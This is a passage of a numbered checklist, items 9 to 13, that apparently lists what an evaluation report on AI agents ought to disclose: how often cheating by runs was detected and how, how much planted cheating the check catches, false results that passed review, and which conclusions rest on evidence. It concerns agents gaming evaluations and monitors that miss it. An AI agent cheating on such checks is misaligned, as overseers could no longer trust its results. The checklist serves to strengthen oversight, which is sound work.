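9. The share of runs in which someone detected cheating, how they looked for it, and how much deliberately planted cheating the same check catches.
10. The share of results that passed review and later proved false, or an upper limit if none did, and how often reviewers miss planted errors.
11. The cost of a false assurance at which the ranking of the agents would change.
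12. The assumptions that several results share, and how the estimated risk changes if each one is false.
13. Which conclusions rest on experiments or proofs, and which rest on judgement alone.
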